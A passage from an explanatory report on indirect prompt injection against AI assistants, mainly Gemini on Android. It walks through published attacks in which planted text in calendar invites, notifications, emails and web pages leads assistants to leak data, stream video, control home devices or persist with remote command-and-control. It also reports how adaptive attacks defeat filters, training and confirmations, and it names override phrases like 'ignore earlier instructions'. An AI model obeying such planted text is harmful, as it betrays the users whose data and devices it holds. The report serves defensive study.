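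The number of stages is also a poor guide to the harm. Yair's false WhatsApp message needed only the first and last stages, since Gemini only read out what the planted text dictated, but a victim who believed the message might hand over confidential documents. The Gemini calendar leak worked only because the attacker could already open the victim's calendar entries, a condition that none of the stages describes.

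The OpenClaw case fits the later stages best. Zenity gained persistence by changing OpenClaw's settings and its SOUL.md file, and established command and control by instructing it to fetch new orders from a server. Only two of the thirty-six attacks that Brodt and colleagues studied had achieved command and control through prompts in this way. In others, the planted text got the assistant to run ordinary malicious software, which then handled command and control. Zenity used both methods. But Zenity needed prompt injection mainly to set up its Telegram connection, so a framework for prompt injection explains little beyond how the attack began.

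The framework is most useful for comparing products. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application is less risky if planted text can get in but can't persist, spread or do anything serious. They also describe how an attack on a phone can spread when a compromised agent uses "elevated OS-level permissions" to start other apps. If they are right, an assistant with deep access to the operating system should be more dangerous than the same assistant in a browser tab.

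### How a phone keeps apps apart

Android treats each installed app much like a separate user on a shared computer. An app can open its own private files but not those of another app, and it needs a permission to do most other things. According to a copy of Android's permission documentation hosted by AICP, a community version of Android, any app can request any permission, but Android decides whether to grant it based on the permission's protection level.

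Android grants some permissions, such as internet access, when the owner installs the app. For others, such as the camera or location, the app must ask the owner. Android normally grants a third kind, called "signature" permissions, only to software that carries the same digital signature as whatever defined the permission. For Android's own signature permissions, that means software from the maker of the phone's system, and an owner can't grant one to a downloaded app by tapping "Allow".

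Permissions also control which programs may connect to each other. Android Developers, Google's reference site for app developers, lists several connections that only the system can make. One lets the phone's own interface request controls from other companies' apps.

Simulated touch shows why such limits matter. If any app could tap anywhere on the screen, a game could open the banking app and press "Send". The developer Pradhan explained in *Change input injection security model to require INJECT_EVENTS permission* that apps used to be able to simulate touches only in their own windows. His change to Android's code made simulating touches through that route require a permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which Android gives to the system and to the shell, the command line developers use to control a phone from a connected computer.

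The e Foundation's published code for its Android-based system lists INJECT_EVENTS at the signature level. A related permission in the same code, marked "Not for use by third-party applications," lets a program create a virtual keyboard whose key presses can reach any window.

Android's accessibility services are one well-known way around this restriction. They can read the screen and press buttons for people who have difficulty doing so, and an owner can give that power to a downloaded app. MITRE ATT&CK's *Input Injection*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking techniques, describes malware called Zen that simulated clicks on adverts and on system prompts to create new Google accounts. The entry recommends warning people against granting accessibility access and notes that companies can restrict it to a list of approved apps.

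### What a built-in assistant holds

An assistant confined by these restrictions can't do much for its owner. The most detailed public account of how far Gemini's access extends beyond them comes from a competition case. The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to let rival AI services use the same Android features as its own, and in 2026 the European Commission set out what that means in practice. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* covers eleven features and describes many of the key ones as "almost exclusively available to Gemini". The Commission was assessing competition, not security, but its list also shows which features planted text might be able to use.

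The default-assistant role determines which assistant answers when the owner presses the home button or says a wake word. Google's wake word works even when the display is off. A long press on the home button can also give the assistant information about what is on the screen.

Google's services can search data from many apps through a central index on the phone, called AppSearch, instead of connecting to each app separately. They can also use live input from the microphone, camera and screen. Apps and users still have some control over what they share, and the Commission requires the same consent conditions to apply to rivals.

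Gemini can use functions that other apps offer it, such as sending a message or creating a note, and can change settings such as Bluetooth. Google's screen automation relies on an Android feature called Computer Control, which Google still reserved for its own services when the Commission issued its decision in July 2026.

Notification access is less exclusive, because the owner can grant it to other apps too. Gemini can also read and reply to messages on a locked phone. Its links to home devices and its long-term memory belong to the user's Google account, so they would exist without a phone. The published attacks used these powers to very different degrees:

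| What the assistant holds | Where it comes from | Harm in published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mail, files and calendar | The account | Deleted events, leaked meetings and company text |
| Long-term memory | The account | False facts about the user |
| Home devices | The account, once the owner links them | Boiler, lights and shutters |
| Notifications | Android, with the owner's consent | False messages from real contacts |
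| Opening apps and addresses | Android | Live video, rough location, a file download |
| Default-assistant role | Android, by the owner's choice | None from the role alone |
| Use on a locked phone | Android and the owner's settings | None shown separately |
| Simulated taps in other apps | Android, reserved for Google's own services | None reported on Gemini |

### Which harms needed the phone

The 2025 study of calendar invitations comes closest to a direct comparison, because it covered Gemini on the web, Gemini on mobile and Google Assistant. Nassi and colleagues deleted a calendar event through the web version, which had no special access to a device. The attacks that opened Zoom or the browser worked only on Android, because they relied on the operating system to launch other apps. But the researchers did not run every attack on every version, so attacks they didn't demonstrate on the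 web may still be possible there.

The researchers rated each attack by how easy it was and how much financial, operational, safety or privacy damage it could do. They rated four scenarios "critical", all involving the mobile version: streaming video of the user, opening the windows, stealing emails and the untested worm. For the web version, they rated deleting events "medium" and planting false facts "low".

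Only one of the four critical scenarios clearly needed the phone. In the email theft, the phone's browser carried the data out, but EchoLeak took data from Copilot through an image on a web page. Brodt and colleagues also list GeminiJack, a December 2025 attack on Google's Gemini Enterprise in which a shared document or calendar invitation led to the theft of corporate data. The worm that Nassi and colleagues imagined would also need a way to get data out, but it could use something other than a phone's browser.

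Controlling the window required the mobile app, because Google offered the Home agent there. But the command went through Google Home, using a link the owner had set up. If Google offered the same tool on the web, an attacker could presumably use it without Android. Home control is therefore a poor example of harm from operating-system access, even though it is the most memorable part of the study.

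The Zoom attack needed a device with a camera and an assistant that could open apps on it. It also exposed a gap in the ordinary permission model. The owner had allowed Zoom to use the camera, and Android enforced that choice, but the permission applied regardless of who had caused Zoom to join a meeting.

However, ordinary Android apps can usually, while in use, open links and other apps, so the assistant did not need a privilege reserved for Google to do this. The attack depended on the assistant running on the phone and having a tool for opening links, so another company's chatbot with both might also have been vulnerable.

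Access to the device matters in other ways. Notifications let anyone who can message the owner put text into Gemini's context, which the web version did not allow. The phone's browser gave attackers another way to send data out after Google had stopped Gemini from loading external images. The device also has information that no mailbox contains, such as live video from the camera. On the study's scale, live video and stolen emails are equally serious breaches of privacy, and a rough location is less serious than either. Access to the phone added new kinds of harm, but an assistant with access only to the user's account could already cause some of the most serious ones.

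The table lacks evidence for the strongest version of the claim, because nobody has shown planted text making Gemini misuse simulated taps, the power that Android restricts most tightly. The phone benchmarks show that research agents with similar powers often follow such text, so the danger is plausible, but those agents ran without Google's restrictions.

The OpenClaw case suggests that special privileges do not explain the most serious harm. Microsoft had given OpenClaw only the rights of an ordinary Windows program. A phone would have kept a downloaded app away from most other apps' data. The danger grows with how much the assistant can reach, whether because it has a privileged position in the system or because the system does little to separate programs.

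### The case for building the assistant into the system

The company that makes the operating system can also protect its assistant in ways an app developer can't. Apple's system can require an unlocked phone or a confirmation before an app's code runs. Google confines screen automation to approved apps in a separate window, and Windows can give an agent its own account. These protections operate outside the model, so they can stop an action even after the model has followed injected instructions.

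An independent assistant can also ask for confirmation, but that step depends on the assistant's own software, and the operating system doesn't enforce it. If the phone's owner gave the assistant accessibility access, it could operate many other apps without the limits of Google's separate window. The operating system's maker also has better information for deciding when to intervene, such as whether the phone is locked and which company signed the app about to receive a tap.

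This suggests that keeping assistants out of the operating system could make people less safe. Many people want software that can order food or answer messages. If the system offers no supported way to do this, some will give accessibility access to any app that promises it and will have to trust its developer to set every limit.

The European decision supports this argument to some extent. The Commission wants rivals to have the same features as Gemini, but it allows Google to restrict five of them to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. The five are screen automation, actions in other apps, control of system settings, central access to app data, and suggestions based on the user's current context. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks.

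Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, reports that a certified assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. The analysis calls this surprising, because the Commission had refused to give Apple similar discretion in an earlier case about connected devices. The explanation it favours is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than such devices, but this is an inference because the Commission had not yet published its full reasoning. The analysis also criticises the conditions as too vague for the regulator to test. The conditions do not address whether Gemini itself is secure enough.

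A vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers can also fix a flaw for everyone at once, as Google did with the notification attacks. This doesn't require operating-system access. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak the same way, although Copilot had no special access to anyone's device. Apple's changes to its on-device model arrived in a system update. OpenClaw's owners have to update their own copies, and anyone who doesn't will keep the flaw.

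A fix that reaches every user at once can still be slow. Google took 89 days to confirm a fix for the notification attacks, and the flaw may have affected many Gemini users in that time. A separate assistant with fewer users would have exposed fewer people, though its developer might have responded more slowly or never fixed the flaw.

The vendors' own protections have a mixed record. The calendar attacks got around the isolation between Gemini's agents, and Yair's false consent got around the confirmations that Google strengthened afterwards. SafeBreach argues that such measures will keep failing as long as one model, which it calls a "magic box", receives instructions from both the user and the system behind the assistant. An attacker then only has to write text that looks legitimate.

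That criticism applies less to rules that don't depend on what the model has read. Planted text can't add an app to Google's approved list just by persuading Gemini, and it can't unlock an iPhone. The argument for a built-in assistant is therefore strongest where the operating system enforces fixed rules and weakest where checks rely on a conversation. The vendor still has to choose to enforce such rules, and each new exception made for convenience weakens them.

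The European decision will make this distinction more important. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to benefit from July 2027, and Google has until 1 August 2027 to open most of the features. Digital Policy Alert reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part. If the decision stands, rival assistants will gain much of Gemini's access while running on their own companies' models. An improved classifier on Google's servers would not protect the rivals' users, but a rule that Android enforces could cover both Gemini and its rivals.

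## Which defences work and how well

Vendors try to stop attacks by filtering text before the model reads it, training the model to ignore planted instructions, asking the user to approve risky actions, and using ordinary code to limit what the assistant can do. Researchers have measured filters and training far more thoroughly than the other two defences.

### Filters and warnings

Gemini's content classifier checks the content Gemini fetches for malicious instructions. If it finds them in everything fetched, Gemini gives no answer. If it finds them in only one email or file, Gemini drops that item and answers from the rest. If it finds none, Gemini answers as usual. Google published no success rate for the classifier or for its reminders to Gemini to keep to the user's task.

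Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind did publish rates for similar measures. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, they tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 without the extra protections of the finished product. In their main test, a user asks Gemini to summarise a meeting invitation. The invitation contains an instruction to copy the user's passport number from elsewhere in the context into the event's description. The attacker also has access to the event and can read the number there, much as in Miggo's calendar leak.

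Programs wrote the attack texts, checked whether they worked and revised them. Against Gemini with no defences, the best program succeeded in nearly every conversation in most tests, and a highly effective text cost less than $10 to produce.

Four of the defences changed what Gemini read:

- examples of attacks, placed before the outside text
- markers spread through the outside text, with an instruction not to trust anything between them
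- a second model that reworded the outside text
- a warning after the outside text, telling Gemini not to reveal private information

Only the warning helped much. It can also stop the assistant from sharing data when the user wants it to, for example when a travel agent needs a passport number.

The other four defences tried to detect attacks, with middling results. One flagged text that looked statistically improbable. The researchers set it to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless texts, a rate they already considered high, but the strongest attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. This kind of filter catches gibberish, but two of the three attack programs wrote ordinary English.

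### Training the model

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 to resist planted instructions. The researchers created conversations in which Gemini used tools and had access to invented private data, and their attack programs generated thousands of successful attack texts. The researchers paired each text with a response that ignored it and did what the user had asked, then trained the model on the pairs. They left the calendar tool out of the training to test whether the resistance would extend to it.

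The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on each model. In both scenarios the target was a passport number.

| Way out | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP (ordinary English) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic (ordinary English) | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search (random characters) | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar event | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar event | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
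| Calendar event | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points on average. Training nearly eliminated the attacks made of random characters, but the best attack written in English still worked almost every time when it was delivered through the calendar. Shi and colleagues also found that more capable models were sometimes easier to attack, because they follow instructions better.

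When the researchers reused 1,799 prompts with attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's resistance to attack if they had stopped there.

Combining defences worked better. In the calendar scenario, the warning alone reduced TAP's success on Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, and the warning combined with the trained Gemini 2.5 reduced it to 6.2%. But the attacks in these tests needed only one extra tool call, and the researchers suspect that the warning would work less well against longer attacks.

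### When attackers adapt to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and the rest against prompt injection. They argue that a defence has to withstand an attacker who knows about it and keeps revising the attack, whereas most developers had tested theirs against a fixed list of old attacks or weak automated ones.

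The prompt injection results include these:

| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor | Classifiers that flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
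| PIGuard | A classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless task and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for MetaSecAlign.

Many successful injected texts presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task, for example as a company rule that anyone who reschedules a meeting must also delete a certain file. Repeating the user's request doesn't help, because the model treats the harmful action as part of that request. Classifiers have trouble detecting such text because it looks like ordinary business mail, and Microsoft's classifier had the same trouble with Aim's email to Copilot. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem.

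More than 500 people took part in an online contest and broke every defence they attacked. On a selected set of cases, the contestants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 69% for the automated search.

These figures are best read as showing what a determined attacker can eventually do, because they come from stronger attackers than most people will face. The researchers had plenty of computing power, and their program had access to each classifier's confidence score. A stranger attacking Gemini can practise on their own account but cannot see that score. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one layer of defence, because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

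Prompt Sandwiching failed while the warning in the Gemini tests succeeded, although both add text after the outside content. The tests used different tasks and attacks, so the rates are not comparable. The wording of the added text probably matters as well. The warning forbids revealing private information, whereas Prompt Sandwiching only repeats the user's request, so an attacker can still claim that revealing the information is part of that request.

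### Rates in the 2026 system cards

In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared system cards, the safety reports that AI companies publish with new models. It found that Anthropic published injection rates for four kinds of use and OpenAI for one, while Google published none for Gemini 3. The best recent figures therefore don't cover Gemini, the model in most of the published attacks on phones.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems and runs attack contests, developed with British and American government institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that contestants wrote and that worked on several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds:

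| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Not stated | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison of itself with its competitors, although Gray Swan built the test. The attacks were also a fixed set, so the criticism by Nasr and colleagues applies. Anthropic accepts that point and reports three further tests, in which the attackers had refined their texts by trying them on models:

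| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The figures are for Opus 5 when it reasons before acting. In the first two settings, the extra safeguard checks tool results for planted instructions. In the browser, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack had to get past both.

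That combination mattered more than the model. It cut the success rate of browser attacks on the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. Safeguards of this kind vary widely in quality, though. In *Prompt injection defenses*, Anthropic reported that an earlier set had reduced the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on a result of zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios. That result comes from Anthropic's own software with its strongest safeguards switched on. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible situations, the result still couldn't rule out a true failure rate of about 2%. Resistance in one setting also doesn't guarantee resistance in another. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in programming,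 compared with 29.7% in the browser.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similarly low success rate for indirect injection attempts, 0.21%, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were internal tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also used to train Astra. Astra may do less well against attackers that use different methods, and Shi and colleagues gave the same caveat about their own training results.

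### Why a low rate still matters

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of the results of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 63%. At Astra's 0.21%, it is about 19%.

Repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if each were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's rates for that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Independent attempts would give 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some situations are much harder to attack than others, and if ten similar texts have failed in one, the eleventh will probably fail too. Results in the programming test were also uneven. Only about 45 of the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 worked, but they were spread over almost a third of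 the scenarios.

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. In the phone benchmark MobileProbe, an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely worked at first, but usually worked once the attacker adapted the texts and revised them after failures.

An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can send one text to many people. If the assistants of 10,000 people read it, a 1% success rate would produce about 100 successes. This estimate assumes that the average rate holds, but not that the attempts are independent. Shi and colleagues were most worried about attacks in which one cheap text works on many people. The sender is more likely to be discovered, though, because a vendor can spot the same text in thousands of mailboxes. Anthropic likewise notes that real attackers have fewer chances than its testers, since repeated attempts make detection more likely.

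### Asking the user

User confirmation can stop an attack after the filter and the model have both failed. It works only if the assistant always asks before the risky action, the user pays attention, and the question contains enough information. Yair's false consent attack on Android got around confirmation because the user answered a different question from the one the system recorded.

Meta notes that a well-designed agent can still fail through a user "blindly confirming" a warning, but gives no figures. The best evidence on approval fatigue, which is agreeing to frequent requests without reading them, comes from older software. *Android Permissions: User Attention, Comprehension, and Behavior* (Felt et al., 2012) found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed online could correctly answer three questions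 about what the permissions meant.

People don't ignore every warning, however. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of Chrome's security certificate warnings. Whether people heed a warning therefore depends heavily on its design and the situation in which it appears.

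An assistant's confirmation requests are more like Android permission requests than a browser's malware warnings, because nearly all of them are for harmless actions. If an assistant asks 20 times a day and one request in a thousand results from an attack, the user will correctly answer "yes" for about 50 days before a request from an attack arrives. Asking less often would keep people more alert, but the assistant would then have to decide which actions need confirmation, and Miggo's leak used an action that looked too harmless to ask about.

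The user also needs to be able to tell a bad approval request from a good one. In an example from Google's June 2025 post, a user asks Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events, and Gemini lists the three events before asking for approval. The user can judge this request because they asked for the deletion and can check every item. Those details would not be enough if the assistant asked to send a summary to an email address the user had never seen, or to open a link whose final destination it had not checked. Ideally, an approval request would show the content, the recipient and whose text led to the action, but the model keeps no reliable record of whose text it was.

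### Meta's Rule of Two in practice

Limits written in ordinary code don't depend on a person's attention or a model's judgement. One such limit is Meta's Rule of Two, which bars an unsupervised agent from having all three of its risky properties at once. Meta describes three ways to apply this to an email assistant:

- It reads only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends, and may then send email by itself.
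- It reads everyone's messages and sends replies by itself, but has no access to the real inbox or any sensitive system. This suits a test environment and is no use to an owner.
- It reads everyone's messages and the whole inbox, but sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

The last version would suit most people, and it brings back the confirmation question. The first relies on trusted senders staying trustworthy, but a friend whose account has been taken over can send planted text, and so can a friend who forwards a stranger's message.

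An agent may change its combination of capabilities during a session if the change can't be reversed. Meta's example is an agent that searches the internet and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any planted text from the web would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send out anything it found in the internal systems.

Meta does not report any tests of the rule, and a figure from such tests would mean little because the protection comes from what the agent cannot do. Meta says the rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer, and Yair's false WhatsApp message was an example of this.

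### One calendar request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a paper from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes CaMeL, a more precise way of limiting an assistant. CaMeL separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads strangers' text, and it tracks where each piece of data came from.

Suppose the user says: "Put the dinner Maya suggested in her last email into my calendar, and invite her."

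1. The planning model receives the user's request and the list of tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that finds Maya's last email, extracts the date, time and place, looks up her address in the contacts, and creates an event with her as a guest.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and the people allowed to read it.
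3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date, time and place. Suppose the email also contains instructions to invite a stranger and open a window. This model may well be fooled, but all it can do is return values for those three fields.
4. The interpreter labels the three values as coming from Maya's email.
5. Before it creates the event, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. The guest's address came from the user's contacts and Maya has already seen what is in her own email, so the policy allows the event. If the program had added notes from a private meeting, the check would have found that Maya may not read them, and it could have stopped or asked the user.
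6. The calendar tool creates the event.

The window stays closed because no line of the program refers to it. The same design would have stopped the calendar attack on Gemini, which depended on an event title reaching the orchestrator. It would also have stopped Miggo's leak, because a question about whether Saturday is free leads to a program that reads events and answers, with no step that creates an event.

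Whoever wrote the text that the second model reads can still choose the values, so an attacker could send the user to the wrong restaurant at the wrong time. If the user asks what Maya wrote, the second model can also show them a false summary dictated by the planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues say that CaMeL does not defend against this kind of attack when no private data leaks.

CaMeL also makes the assistant less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks such as handling email, banking and booking travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without the defence. The design has most trouble with requests where the next step depends on the text the assistant reads. If the user says "do what the plumber's email asks", the planning model can't write a program without reading the email. Personal assistants get many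 requests like this, so the drop in completed tasks could be larger on a phone.

Somebody also has to write the security policies, and if a policy is too strict, users will have to approve so many actions that approval fatigue returns. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for using the design in companies, objects that CaMeL's restricted version of the programming language Python is still flexible enough to make strong guarantees about the flow of data difficult. The paper recommends a simpler language built for security. It also notes that CaMeL, unlike containers such as those in Windows, can check where the data in each outgoing message came from.

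Microsoft has a comparable design called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Shi and colleagues recommend combining CaMeL with trained models, but Google's public descriptions of Gemini's protections mention simpler rules. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation, removal of unsafe web addresses and rules on which tools may follow one another. Google can change these through a settings file, which is faster than retraining a model. The rules on tool order are closest to CaMeL, since they could stop a calendar request from ending in a command to the Home agent, but Gavish gives no example of one and no success rates.

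### Whether the problem can be solved

The companies that sell these assistants do not promise a complete fix. Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Shi and colleagues report an academic consensus that training alone cannot fully remove the weakness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls prevention impossible in the general case but notes that defenders are getting much better in specific cases.

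Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the text also controls every tool the model can call, and to design the system so that this is tolerable. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, he says, a language model may be the wrong technology. He distrusts lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several tries and the early failures may reveal the attack.

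He compares prompt injection to SQL injection. SQL injection attacks on websites peaked around 2010, when many sites used databases but few had protection, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of break-ins. He expects a similar wave of attacks if companies add language models to most of their applications without planning for injection.

These statements rest on how current models process text and on years of failed attempts to make other kinds of AI model robust against hostile inputs, not on mathematical proof. They also concern the model itself, and a system built around the model can be more secure. CaMeL does not make its second model any harder to fool, but a fooled model in that design cannot open a window. Such limits can reduce harmful actions and data leaks, but it is unclear how much convenience people will give up for them. False answers have no comparable fix,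 because the user has asked the assistant to pass on what a stranger wrote.

### What a user can switch off

Users can't install CaMeL on their phones, but they can remove some of the same connections by hand. The assistant can't use a disconnected tool, whatever instructions the planted text contains.

| Setting | What it prevents | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Gemini's access to notifications on Android | Text messages as a way in | Hearing messages while driving |
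| Add only invitations that the user has accepted | Strangers' event titles entering the calendar unasked | Automatic calendar entries |
| Disconnect Google Home from Gemini | Planted commands to windows, boilers and lights | Controlling the home through Gemini |
| Disconnect Gmail, Calendar and Drive from Gemini | Reading strangers' emails and leaking private ones | Summaries, searches and questions about the schedule |
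| Delete saved memories and turn the feature off | Planted facts that affect later conversations | An assistant that remembers preferences |
| Leave Windows' agent features off, as they are by default | Agents reading and changing the user's files | Help with sorting files and operating apps |

Someone who rarely uses Gemini to control the house loses almost nothing by disconnecting the two, and removes the most physical of the harms in the published attacks. Disconnecting mail and calendar protects more data but removes much of the reason to have an assistant. People who keep those connections can avoid adding to the risk by leaving approvals switched on in any tool that offers them.

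Starting a new conversation after the assistant has read outside content takes little effort and would have stopped the delayed calendar attacks, because their planted condition disappears with the chat. It does not help against an instruction that takes effect immediately, as in EchoLeak, or one that the assistant has already saved to its memory.

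## How large the risk is outside the laboratory

Disconnecting an assistant from mail or home devices makes it less convenient, so whether it is worth doing depends partly on how likely an attack is. The 2025 Gemini study rated most of its attacks as high risks because they were easy to carry out. But searches for planted instructions on the web and in email have mostly found pranks, advertising and attempts to keep AI programs off websites.

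### How the Gemini study scored its attacks

Nassi and colleagues adapted their scoring method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. The method combines a grade for the harm an attack could do with a grade for how likely the attack is.

They graded financial, operational, safety and privacy damage separately, from negligible to critical, and used the highest grade as the overall harm. A financial loss under $100 is minor, and one over $10,000 is critical. They graded the opened window "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident at home. The overall grade would be critical even if the attack only raised the shutters, since people could still see in.

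They calculated likelihood as the mean of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores meaning an easier attack. The table shows the scores for the window attack. The last column is the same as the middle column except for one score.

| Factor | No defences | With the defences the authors propose | Same defences, attacker has only a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of specialist processors) | 3 |
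| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a doctorate in AI) | 1 |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the protections work inside) | 0 |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) | 0 |
| User interaction | 2 (an everyday request) | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 1.17 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood | Very likely | Unlikely | Moderately likely |
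| Risk | Critical | Medium | High |

"Very likely" here means an attack would be easy. None of the six factors measures how many people want to attack Gemini users, how often the model follows the planted text, or whether the invitation reaches the calendar.

Averaging the scores also hides obstacles. The phishing scenario scores 0 for user interaction because the victim has to type in personal details, but its mean is still 2.17, which counts as "likely". If victims almost never complete a necessary step, the attack almost never works, however easy the rest is.

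The study's best-known result is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk. It lists 14 threats and rates four as critical, two as very high and four as high, which is 71%. The difference is too small to matter, and may arise because the summary table has separate calendar and email rows for the Zoom attack. Counting both rows would give 11 of 15, or 73%. Leaving out the three scenarios without an experiment also gives 73% (8 of 11), so the untested worm does not inflate the share.

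### How much the proposed defences would help

Nassi and colleagues estimated that their proposed defences would leave all 14 risks at medium or below. They did not build these defences or attack a system that had them, so the estimate is untested. The abstract refers to "deployed mitigations", but they scored their own proposals, not the fixes that Google announced.

The window's risk is only narrowly rated medium. Its mean score is 1.17, and a mean of 1.2 or more counts as "moderately likely". One more point on any factor except opportunity, which already has the maximum of 3, would raise the risk to high. If the attacker used a laptop instead of a cluster, the score would rise by two points.

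Yair's notification attack needed only ordinary sentences and no inside knowledge, which suggests that the laptop is the better assumption, although Google had not announced every measure that the authors assumed. If his attack scores 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for knowledge, 0 for preparation and 2 for user interaction, the mean is 2.0 and the risk for the window is very high. A stricter scorer might give him 1 for expertise, since he already knew Gemini well, and 0 for knowledge, since he had to work out how the check behaved. The mean would then be 1.5 and the risk high.

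The scores also don't reflect how many defences apply to each attack. The authors list all five of their main measures for opening apps but only one for the attack that deleted a calendar event, yet both attacks get the same six scores. That one measure asks the user to confirm when an agent calls several tools in a single response. It might not have applied to the deletion, because the attack waited for the user's next reply before it called the second tool.

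### Three searches for planted instructions

Three studies published in 2026 looked for planted instructions outside research tests. The most detailed, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.2 billion web addresses. Google searched the same public archive of web pages, Common Crawl, and reported in April. Microsoft (2026) looked at links in email over 60 days.

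| | What it counted | Evidence that any worked | What the searcher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages, some from two other sources | Models followed them in 81 of 5,200 tests | Nothing connected with the study |
| Google | No totals, but a 32% rise in malicious ones from November 2025 to February 2026 | None reported | Gemini |
| Microsoft | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Results varied, and it did not count successes | Copilot, and security software that the post recommends |

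### What was on the web

Planted instructions are rare on the public web. In Common Crawl, Khodayari and colleagues found them on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. They searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and checked the matches because many came from articles about prompt injection. In 95% of the cases, the text followed one of 54 templates.

The most common aim was to disrupt the model reading the page, usually by making it output random numbers or nonsense. The researchers class these 8,894 cases as offensive. But site operators had written most of the planted text they found, and its main targets were programs that collect web pages in bulk, so much of it was probably meant to keep those programs away. Another 4,093 cases tried to protect personal information or copyright, and 3,096 tried to reveal whether a visitor was an AI. (One case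 can have several aims.)

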